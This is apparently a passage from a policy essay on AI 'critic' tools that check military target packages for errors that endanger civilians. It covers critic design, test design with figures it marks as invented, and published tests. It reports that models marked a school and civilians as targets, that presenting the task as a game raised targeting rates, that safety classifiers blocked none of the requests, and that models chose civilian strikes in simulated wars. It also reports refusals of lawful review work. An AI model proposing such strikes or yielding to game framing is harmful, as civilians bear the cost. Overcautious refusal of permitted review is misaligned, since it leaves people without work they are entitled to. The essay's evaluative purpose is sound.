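Australian forces had already tested symbol recognition in the field. Palantir's tool for detecting people passing through partly fulfils the first proposal, although the magazine describes it as a source of information for targeting staff, not an alarm for a crew about to fire. US reviewers can request software that compares old and new images, according to Albergotti's sources, but that is not an automatic alert. No known public evidence shows that US forces have made either that comparison or the alert for swapped vehicles a standard step.

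Lewis and Ilachinski themselves doubted that armed forces would adopt such tools. They observed that militaries had bought precision weapons to hit targets more effectively, and they saw none seeking equipment to protect civilians. Palantir's check is a partial exception, but the later cuts to the Pentagon's civilian harm staff suggest their doubt was reasonable.

Their 2022 judgement that AI was too narrow for open-ended tasks, such as finding another way to achieve a mission, is out of date. Current language models can read a whole package and propose other explanations or plans, so a critic can now try to challenge the identification itself.

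### Design choices

An AI critic could run while the analyst is writing, when the analyst submits the package, or just before the strike. Problems are easiest to fix early, but an analyst who sees the objections while drafting may reword a weak claim until the warning disappears. A critic that runs just before the strike can use the newest information, but by then everyone expects the attack to go ahead. A sensible compromise would be to run it on the submitted package, then again before approval and before the attack. It should also run whenever the weapon, the aimpoint or the no-strike list changes.

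The command must also decide what effect an objection has. Staff may routinely dismiss objections if it takes only one click, but if every objection can stop a strike, a false alarm could leave troops under fire. Most objections should therefore require a written answer from a named person. A few that rest on plain facts, such as an aimpoint on a listed hospital or imagery past the limit with no extension, could hold up the package until someone resolves them. The 2015 rules already call for action in both cases, so the hold would mainly enforce them. Self-defence should be exempt.

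A critic could also help a command pause a whole group of strikes. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Feffer asks why Maven has no equally clear public requirement to slow down after grave civilian harm. A critic would make such a rule practical because it could list every pending package with the weakness that led to the harm. After a strike on a school that an outdated record listed as military, for example, the command could hold strikes on all fixed sites with equally old records until analysts had rechecked them.

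Palantir leaves the radius and most of the sources to the customer. Commanders need some control because they know the area and the weapon. But an officer under pressure to approve targets could choose a radius of 50 metres and miss the apartment block and the clinic. An office outside the approval chain should set a minimum radius and a minimum list of sources, which local staff could extend but not reduce. The radius should cover at least the largest applicable hazard area, including the one for people outdoors.

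The errors a critic can find also depend on its sources. If it has only the analyst's own files, it can still find contradictions and unsupported claims. But it needs new information of the kind Wolf discusses, such as a fresh image or a local phone directory, to expose a false record that everyone has copied.

A similar problem arises if one language model summarises the intelligence and then reviews the resulting package, because it may misread the same sentence both times. A second supplier's model might avoid some of these repeated errors, though it would still be reading the same sentence. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Claude has powered Maven's language-model tools, and that the Pentagon has reached agreements with other suppliers after a dispute with Anthropic. The command would have to retest the critic whenever it changed the model.

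The critic's log should show the data searched, the radius, every objection, each answer and who gave it. Palantir's software already records changes to a target. The log should also keep the results of earlier runs, because a result with no objections is weak evidence if staff got it by removing a source and running the critic again.

Finally, staff can easily mistake an empty list of objections for clearance. For each check, the program should show whether it found an objection, found none, or could not carry out the check. It should also state the limits of a clean result, for example "no school found in three lists, the newest of which is 14 months old". A green tick or a total score would hide those limits, and a total score could also let a correct calculation offset a doubtful identification.

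### A sample report on the warehouse

Suppose the warehouse package contains the old image, the intercepted call and the informant's report. The no-strike list includes the clinic and the nearby food store. The casualty estimate is four for a day attack, below the threshold of five, and the restricted target list forbids a strike while the clinic is open. The critic's report might read:

> **Warehouse, nominated as an arms store**
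>
> **To resolve before approval**
>
> 1. The newest image is 140 days old. The package contains no extension of the 90-day limit.
> 2. The no-strike list places a food store 40 metres away, where the image shows an empty yard. The entry may refer to this warehouse.
> 3. The planned time is 10:30. The clinic is open from 08:00 to 16:00, and the target's restrictions forbid a strike during those hours.
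>
> **Written answer required**
>
> 4. Only the informant mentions rockets. The crates are closed, and the caller mentions "goods". The package does not consider whether these could be food aid.
> 5. An aid agency's notice from 33 days ago probably refers to this building. The match relies on a description, not an address.
> 6. The casualty estimate has no line for people inside the warehouse. Items 2 and 5 suggest that there may be some.
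> 7. The package does not mention that stored arms could explode and cause harm beyond the estimated area.
>
> **Not checked**
>
> - There is no newer image to show changes since the damage estimate.
> - No source covers the building's use at night.
>
> **No objection, within the limits stated**
>
> The absence of an objection does not clear the target.
>
> - The arithmetic is correct for the figures entered. The number of residents comes from a standard table.
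> - No separate buildings are visible within the outline in the 140-day-old image.
>
> **Suggested next step**
>
> The building could be watched for two nights and the morning between them, to check for armed guards, people sleeping there and families collecting parcels.

The report does not mention the 60 displaced people in the warehouse, because no source mentions them. It does point out that there has been no night-time observation, which would probably reveal them. If the commander sends a drone, its crew may see families going in at dusk. If the analyst replies that the area has been quiet and a senior officer accepts that answer, the families may remain undiscovered.

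### The case against AI critics

An AI critic could make a bad package look more trustworthy by adding a fourth reassurance to the target identification, the lawyer's advice and the low damage estimate. Analysts could also learn which wording avoids objections. Showing which checks the critic did not complete and keeping a log should both help, but neither will ensure that a hurried commander reads the critic's full output. A force should not rely on a lack of objections until it has measured how many errors the critic misses.

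Mistaken objections also do harm. Wolf notes that an additional check takes time and will lead people to reject some real targets. If the warehouse does hold rockets, two nights of observation might give the enemy time to use them.

Even a good AI critic would address only some of the barriers to reducing civilian harm. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, lists four: access to technology, flaws in human thinking, weak procedures, and inadequate training and institutions. A critic is new technology and might counter an analyst's bias, but trained staff would still have to investigate its objections. Marguiles also argues that systematic efforts to reduce harm are part of the legal duty to take constant care to spare civilians. On that view, a force with access to an effective critic would have a legal reason to use it.

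Another objection is that these tools mainly speed up strikes. Palantir's marketing gives this some support, since the company promises in the 2023 brochure to reduce the total time needed to make decisions. In a letter to a human rights organisation, Palantir (2025) wrote that it takes account of customers' legal obligations and their need to make critical decisions "quickly and confidently". Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a non-profit group, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI might help armed forces reduce civilian casualties, but she saw a tension between its speed and the need to study the people living around a target.

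David Deptula, the retired general who criticised the zero-casualty limit, sees speed as a benefit. He recalled planners telling him in 2015 that approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days, because some strikes required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed. Faster checks can also leave more time for analysis. Drew Cukor, who founded Project Maven, said staff once spent about 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it.

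The benefit to civilians depends on how a command uses the time an AI critic saves. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. That comparison measures productivity, not how often the targets were correct. A command that wants a critic to protect civilians should limit the number of packages per reviewer before it introduces the tool, because otherwise the saved time may go into more strikes.

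Deptula welcomes such tools for campaigns like the one in Afghanistan but thinks they would not suit a war with China. He expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, many of them far from civilians, such as an invasion fleet or a commander in a deeply buried headquarters. He is right that a warship at sea needs few of these checks. But the number of targets is also a reason to automate, since a program could examine 10,000 packages a day much faster than people could. The command would be short of people to answer the program's objections. If one package in ten had a serious objection that took 20 minutes to resolve, it would need about 42 people working eight hours a day.

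An unnamed Pentagon official told the magazine that relying on speed greatly increases the risk to civilians, and that Chinese jamming could send weapons off course. A critic that reviews packages could not prevent jamming. But the Minab strike supports the official's concern about speed. It took place on the rushed first day of a war against another state, beside a naval base where planners might have expected few civilians.

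## Testing whether an AI critic catches errors

Before relying on an AI critic, a command can test it on target packages whose faults the testers already know. The testers count the faults it catches and misses, and how often it objects to a sound package.

### Building the test set

The most realistic test cases are the target packages behind real mistakes, such as the Belgrade package with an embassy's coordinates or the Minab entry that described a school as a military site. Testers have to limit each file to what staff could have known at the time, because an internet search today would return many articles about the Minab school.

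A language model may also have been trained on those articles. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes a test in which models had to work out where people lived from old public tweets. To check for memorisation, the researchers also gave each model the pseudonyms of 185 users without their tweets, and no model did better than always guessing New York. Testers could likewise give a critic a target's name and coordinates without the package. If the critic can already describe the strike, they can't use that case to test how it assesses evidence.

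Real cases are also too few, so testers have to plant faults in sound target packages. In the warehouse package, they could swap the newest image for an old one, move the aimpoint 40 metres, change the function code or delete a report that families had moved in. They then know exactly what is wrong and can make as many test cases as they need.

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. If a tester moves the aimpoint but forgets to update the damage estimate, the critic can flag the mismatch without detecting that the aimpoint is on the wrong building. Testers should carry each fault through the whole file, as a mistaken analyst would. They should also make harmless edits to the packages without planted faults, so that the critic can't use signs of editing to find the faults.

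The test should include some faults that the critic can find only with evidence from outside the package, such as a phone directory or a new image. It should also include faults that no available source reveals. In those cases, the best answer is that nobody has checked the building's current use.

It is harder to confirm that a target package is sound than to confirm that it is faulty, because a warehouse could pass every review with 60 people asleep inside. Experts should examine the packages presumed sound more thoroughly than in an ordinary review, then re-examine any that the critic objects to. Some objections that appear false will turn out to identify faults the experts missed.

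Testers should count a catch only when the objection identifies the actual fault. "The imagery is old" was true of the Minab entry, but it would not count as a catch because it doesn't identify the school. Without this rule, a critic that made the same vague objection to every package would get a perfect score.

### Results for each type of fault

Suppose testers plant 50 faults of each of four types, one per package, and add 200 sound packages. All the results here are invented.

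| Type of fault | Caught | Missed | False objections in 200 sound packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagery past its age limit | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Aimpoint on the wrong building | 41 | 9 | 3 |
| Civilians missing from the damage estimate | 24 | 26 | 9 |
| Target misidentified | 15 | 35 | 14 |

The critic caught 130 of the 200 planted faults (65%), but that rate means little because testers could raise it by planting more old images, which are easy to find. The critic missed 70% of the misidentifications, which are a leading cause of civilian harm.

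Fifty cases also leave considerable uncertainty. Catching 15 of 50 errors is consistent with a true catch rate of about 19% to 44%, at 95% confidence. Even the perfect score on old imagery is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6%.

### How often an objection is right

A command also needs to know how many of the critic's objections will be worth acting on. Suppose 20 of 1,000 packages have a serious fault. The critic catches 80% of those faults and wrongly objects to 5% of the other packages.

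| | Critic objects | Critic does not object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious fault | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No serious fault | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 objections, about one in four, are right. The critic wrongly objects to a small share of the sound packages, but sound packages outnumber faulty ones 49 to 1.

This is still a good result. If each objection takes 20 minutes to resolve, staff spend about 22 hours and can correct 16 serious faults. The chance of a serious fault in a package without an objection also falls from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 234. But four of those 935 packages still have serious faults, and nobody knows which ones.

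The share of objections that are correct depends heavily on how common faults are. If testers use 500 faulty and 500 sound packages, the same critic makes 400 correct objections and 25 false ones, so 94% are correct. A supplier could truthfully advertise that figure even though most of the critic's objections in the command's daily use would be wrong. Testers should therefore report the catch rate and the false-objection rate separately, and the command should apply them to its own fault rate, which it can estimate by examining a random sample of its packages in depth.

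Keeping the false-objection rate to 5% per package also requires a much lower rate for each check when a critic runs several. If a critic runs ten checks that err independently, and each wrongly objects to 5% of sound packages, about 40% of sound packages will get at least one false objection. For the overall rate to stay at 5%, each check can wrongly object to only about 1 in 200 sound packages.

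Making the critic more sensitive also produces more false objections. Suppose a different setting catches 95% of faults but wrongly objects to 20% of sound packages. It finds three more faults and makes 147 more false objections, which would take staff 49 hours to resolve. The extra work may be worthwhile when planners have months to prepare targets. In a crisis, staff might dismiss all the objections because there are so many.

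### Whether analysts correct the package

Catching an error protects people only if someone then corrects the package or withdraws it. Testers should therefore randomly assign analysts to work with or without the critic, give both groups the same packages and compare the faults that remain. They should also record the time taken and how many sound targets each group dropped. The people who judge the final packages should not know which group produced them. They should also check that the corrections are real, because an analyst might satisfy the critic by changing "rockets" to "probable rockets" without looking for new evidence.

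Such a trial can show whether people search less carefully when the critic finds nothing. Suppose reviewers without a critic find 8 of 20 serious faults, or 40%. With a critic that flags 16 of the 20, they correct 12 of those. They look less closely at the packages it doesn't flag and find only 20% of the four remaining faults, or about one. The total still rises from 8 to about 13.

Now suppose the critic catches only 20% of one type of fault, such as misidentification. Reviewers correct three of the four faults it flags. They then find 20% of the other 16, or about three, so the total falls from 8 without the critic to about 6 with it. The command would have been better off without the critic for this type of fault, even though every catch was useful. Testing the software alone would not have revealed this.

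### When two checks miss the same faults

Adding a second check can make up for a weak one only if it catches faults that the first misses. If two checks each miss 20% of faults and their misses are independent, together they miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. If they miss the same faults, together they still miss 20%. Out of 20 faulty packages, about one would go undetected in the first case and four in the second.

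In general:

share both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

The last figure rises towards 100% when the critic and the nominator share data. An AI critic that reads only the database behind the original nomination would repeat that database's errors, as the second database did in the Belgrade case.

Checks that use separate data may still not be independent, because some faults are hard for all of them to catch. An imagery analyst and an AI critic could both miss a clinic hidden inside an apartment block. Suppose half of all faults are easy and two checks always catch them, while each check misses 40% of the hard half. Each check then misses 20% of all faults. Even if their misses on the hard faults are unrelated, both miss 16% of that half, or 8% of all faults, which is twice the 4% found by multiplying their overall miss rates.

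Testers can measure the overlap by giving both checks the same faulty packages and counting the faults that neither catches. They should also plant some errors in the shared database, for example by changing a school's code to that of a barracks. If neither check catches these errors, the command needs a source outside the database more than it needs a third check.

### Current models asked to find targets

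Most published tests of language models in this field measure whether they will propose targets. In November 2026, the evaluation company Vals AI published one that included the Minab school. For Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov tested whether models would refuse to play a part in an autonomous weapons system. They used three settings:

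- **Drone images.** Models marked targets in views of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, which contained soldiers, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics.
- **A battlefield survey.** Models reported whether they could see people at a series of locations. Simulated strikes followed positive reports, and the models then saw the casualties. Most carried on.
- **Satellite images.** Models marked and ranked targets in real images of the part of Minab where the school stands beside the base.

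The tests covered 14 models from eight developers, and the satellite images dated from 2024 and 2025, before the strike, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). It gives these figures for how often four of the models marked the school, with 32 trials for each condition:

| Model | Ordinary request | Task presented as a game |
|---|---|---|
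| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 69% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 0% | 34% |

For Claude Opus 5.5, the two percentages correspond to 22 and 23 of 32 trials, so presenting the task as a game made no meaningful difference.

A model that refuses to mark any target will score zero for marking a school, so the zeros for OpenAI's models do not show that they recognised one. *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that, in the drone images, GPT-6 Astra selected at least one target 6% of the time on an ordinary request and 92% of the time when told it was playing a video game. Its zero for the school may therefore largely reflect refusals.

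Differences in how readily models name targets also complicate comparisons between generations. According to the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il, Claude Opus 4.5, released a year earlier, named at least one target in 6% of the satellite trials, compared with 92% for Opus 5.5. The older model was less likely to mark the school mainly because it rarely marked anything, and it might have been no better at telling a school from a barracks.

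EconoTimes reports that Anthropic told TechCrunch the tested examples broke its rules and that it was developing more safeguards. OpenAI said it was working on changes to its models' training that would cover drones. In September, Anthropic had already announced new classifiers, programs that screen requests, to block this kind of misuse. Vals AI found that classifiers blocked none of its requests to any company's model, though they may have been built for different requests.

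Jaff and Ozerov's test is good evidence that models will propose targets, including protected ones, when asked. They did not measure how accurately the models identified targets, whether the results complied with the law of war or how the models would perform in real military work. They also did not ask any model to decide on a strike.

It is much weaker evidence about how the same models would do as critics. A model may have marked the school because it could not tell what the building was, in which case it would probably also miss the error in an analyst's package. Or it may have marked everything inside or near a base because the request was for targets. In that case, it might notice the football pitch if asked what was wrong with calling the building a naval facility.

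A small change to the test would help separate these explanations. Testers could give each model the same images with two equally short packages, one calling the school a naval facility and the other identifying a real military building inside the base, and ask for objections to each. A good critic would object to the first identification and accept the second, while a critic that objected to both would show only that it was cautious.

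### Simulated wars and exam questions

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) also measured what language models propose, using 90 simulated international crises. In each, one model played all six countries for 14 turns and chose up to three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. The list included strikes on five kinds of civilian target, such as hospitals and refugee camps, and on five dual-use targets, such as ports and power facilities.

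| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Six countries could take up to 252 actions in a simulation, so civilian strikes were a small share even for LLaMA-3.1, but no lawful planner should choose them. The expected harm per civilian or dual-use strike also rose during the simulations, from an average of 16.5 casualties in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall based these casualty values on a few historical attacks and uses them only to compare models.

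The menu labelled each target, so a model that chose "civilian hospital" had not mistaken the building for something else. The test therefore measures willingness to attack and gives little evidence of whether a model can catch a mistaken identification. Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strike options may have encouraged aggression and that there was no human comparison. All three models are now old.

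In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested knowledge of the rules with 519 multiple-choice questions. They used language models to write these from passages in US texts on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics, and people then checked the questions. One question is about the limits on an attack likely to cause 15 civilian casualties, and the correct answer combines proportionality with the duty to take feasible precautions. Another is about an ethics official's duty to answer requests about an officer's financial disclosure.

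The best of the 21 models scored 95.4% and the weakest 81.1%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Most of the models are a generation or more old, and newer ones would probably do better. The test does not measure how well a model proposes or criticises nominations. A critic needs to know the rules, but its harder job is to notice when the package omits a relevant fact, such as the people in the warehouse, and every question in the test already states the relevant facts.

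*WARBENCH* (2026) used 136 scenarios to test military decisions, a task closer to proposing strikes than to criticising them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.0% for compliance with the law of war, while Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on field equipment, scored 31.0%. Small models often authorised strikes on hospitals and showed no sign of having recognised that they were protected. A small model used as a critic on an aircraft without a connection to headquarters could make the same mistake.

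### The missing test

Nobody appears to have published a test of how many faults AI models catch in finished target packages. The closest may be a 2025 study by Mavi and colleagues. As Drinkall describes it, they gave models unlawful targeting orders and recorded whether the models refused. This resembles review in that the models had to reject someone else's proposal. But the orders were explicitly unlawful, whereas a dangerous package looks lawful because a fact is wrong or missing. A refusal also doesn't show an analyst what to correct.

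A critic can fail by refusing to answer. In *WARBENCH*, the commercial models refused every scenario connected with the Arab-Israeli conflict. Johns and colleagues found that some models refused to answer questions about lawful uses of force, though the highest refusal rate was only 1.7%. A target package for a warehouse full of rockets uses many of the same words as a request for help with an attack, so safeguards meant to stop models from proposing targets could also stop a critic from checking them. Testers should record a refusal as "not checked" rather than "no objections".

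Anthropic's September tests suggest that current models can read enough material for the job. In one test, a typical case contained about 37,000 words of simulated social media posts, which would take a person about two and a half hours to read. Claude Mythos Preview produced its assessment in about 11 minutes. The model had to link accounts belonging to the same person and classify the people behind them, so the result shows that a model can combine scattered evidence quickly, but not whether it would notice that an analyst had combined the evidence wrongly.

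### Testing the staff and the tempo as well

Even a trial with analysts leaves out much of what happens in a war. In *Testing the Limits*, Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey, a scholar of international law, argue for testing the whole system: the model, its data and displays, the people using it, the chain of command and the speed at which they work. They point out that a model with acceptable results in a fixed test may behave differently in an operation where people have seconds to judge each of thousands of results. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes a similar argument about Minab, where public debate has focused on whether an AI system misidentified the school.

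If the targeting platform did mark the Minab entries as out of date, a test of its warnings alone would have counted that as a success.

Testing the whole system is also useful because a fault gets corrected only if every step works. Suppose a critic catches 80% of serious faults, its objection reaches the right person 90% of the time, that person agrees with it 75% of the time, and the commander waits for the correction in 80% of those cases. Multiplying these rates shows that 43% of serious faults get corrected. Raising the critic's catch rate to 90% would increase that to 49%, while having the commander always wait would increase it to 54%. The command might therefore gain more from a rule about waiting than from a better model, but it would need to measure every step to know.

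A command could test an AI critic in an exercise lasting several days, using its real staff and software. Organisers would plant faults in some target packages without telling anyone which ones. They would increase the load from 50 packages a day to 500 and count how many faults remained at final approval. A junior analyst should have to present some of the critic's objections to an impatient senior officer, because a correct objection may fail at that point.

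Such exercises are expensive, and a poor result can be hard to trace to one cause. Suppliers also replace their models every few months, so a command could not repeat the full exercise for each new version. It would make sense to run the fixed set of test packages whenever the model changes, and hold the full exercise once or twice a year and before a major operation. The fixed test can show whether a new model has become worse at spotting misidentified targets, but the full exercise is still needed to check whether officers have stopped reading the objections.

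Armed forces can also measure speed instead of accuracy. In its annual report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the Pentagon said that a new map layer for Maven and an AI assistant had cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey note that nobody has independently verified this and that saving time is different from improving accuracy. Such a reduction could be excellent if the number of errors did not rise. The organisers could have checked this by planting errors in the information and counting how many the staff validated.

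Shoker and Dorsey want governments to prove before deployment that such systems can operate within the law. That is reasonable for software that proposes targets. A critic is somewhat different because a force without one still attacks targets, with only its existing checks. The command should require evidence that the critic and the staff together leave fewer faults than the staff alone, and should not reduce any existing check until it has that evidence.

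### What records of real strikes would add

A force can plant errors in target packages to measure how often an AI critic misses each known type. But to learn how common each type is in real packages, or to find types that nobody thought to plant, it would have to run the critic on the packages behind past strikes, using only the information available at the time, and compare the critic's objections with what investigators later found.

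A test of an AI critic on past strikes would need a random sample as well as the notorious cases. A critic that objected to every target package that led to a known disaster might have objected just as often to packages for strikes that went well. The sample would also have to be large. If 2% of packages have a serious fault, testers would need to investigate about 5,000 strikes to find 100 naturally occurring examples.

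The main difficulty is knowing which strikes went well. If a force treats every strike without a confirmed civilian casualty as sound, it will count some of the critic's correct objections as false. Shoker and Dorsey report that Airwars documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war, and that its later investigation found a gap between recorded harm and what the Pentagon acknowledges. Testers should use outside records as well as the military's own. They should classify the outcome as unknown where nobody has visited the site or spoken to witnesses.

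Records of strikes also leave out the targets that a force decided not to attack. If an AI critic flags the warehouse and the commander withdraws it, there is no strike to investigate, so nobody learns whether the objection was right. The command would therefore know about the critic's misses but very little about its false objections, some of which may have left rockets in the enemy's hands. It could fill part of this gap by continuing to watch a random sample of withdrawn targets. If families collect food parcels from the warehouse the next morning, the objection was probably right, but if soldiers load rockets onto a truck, it was wrong.
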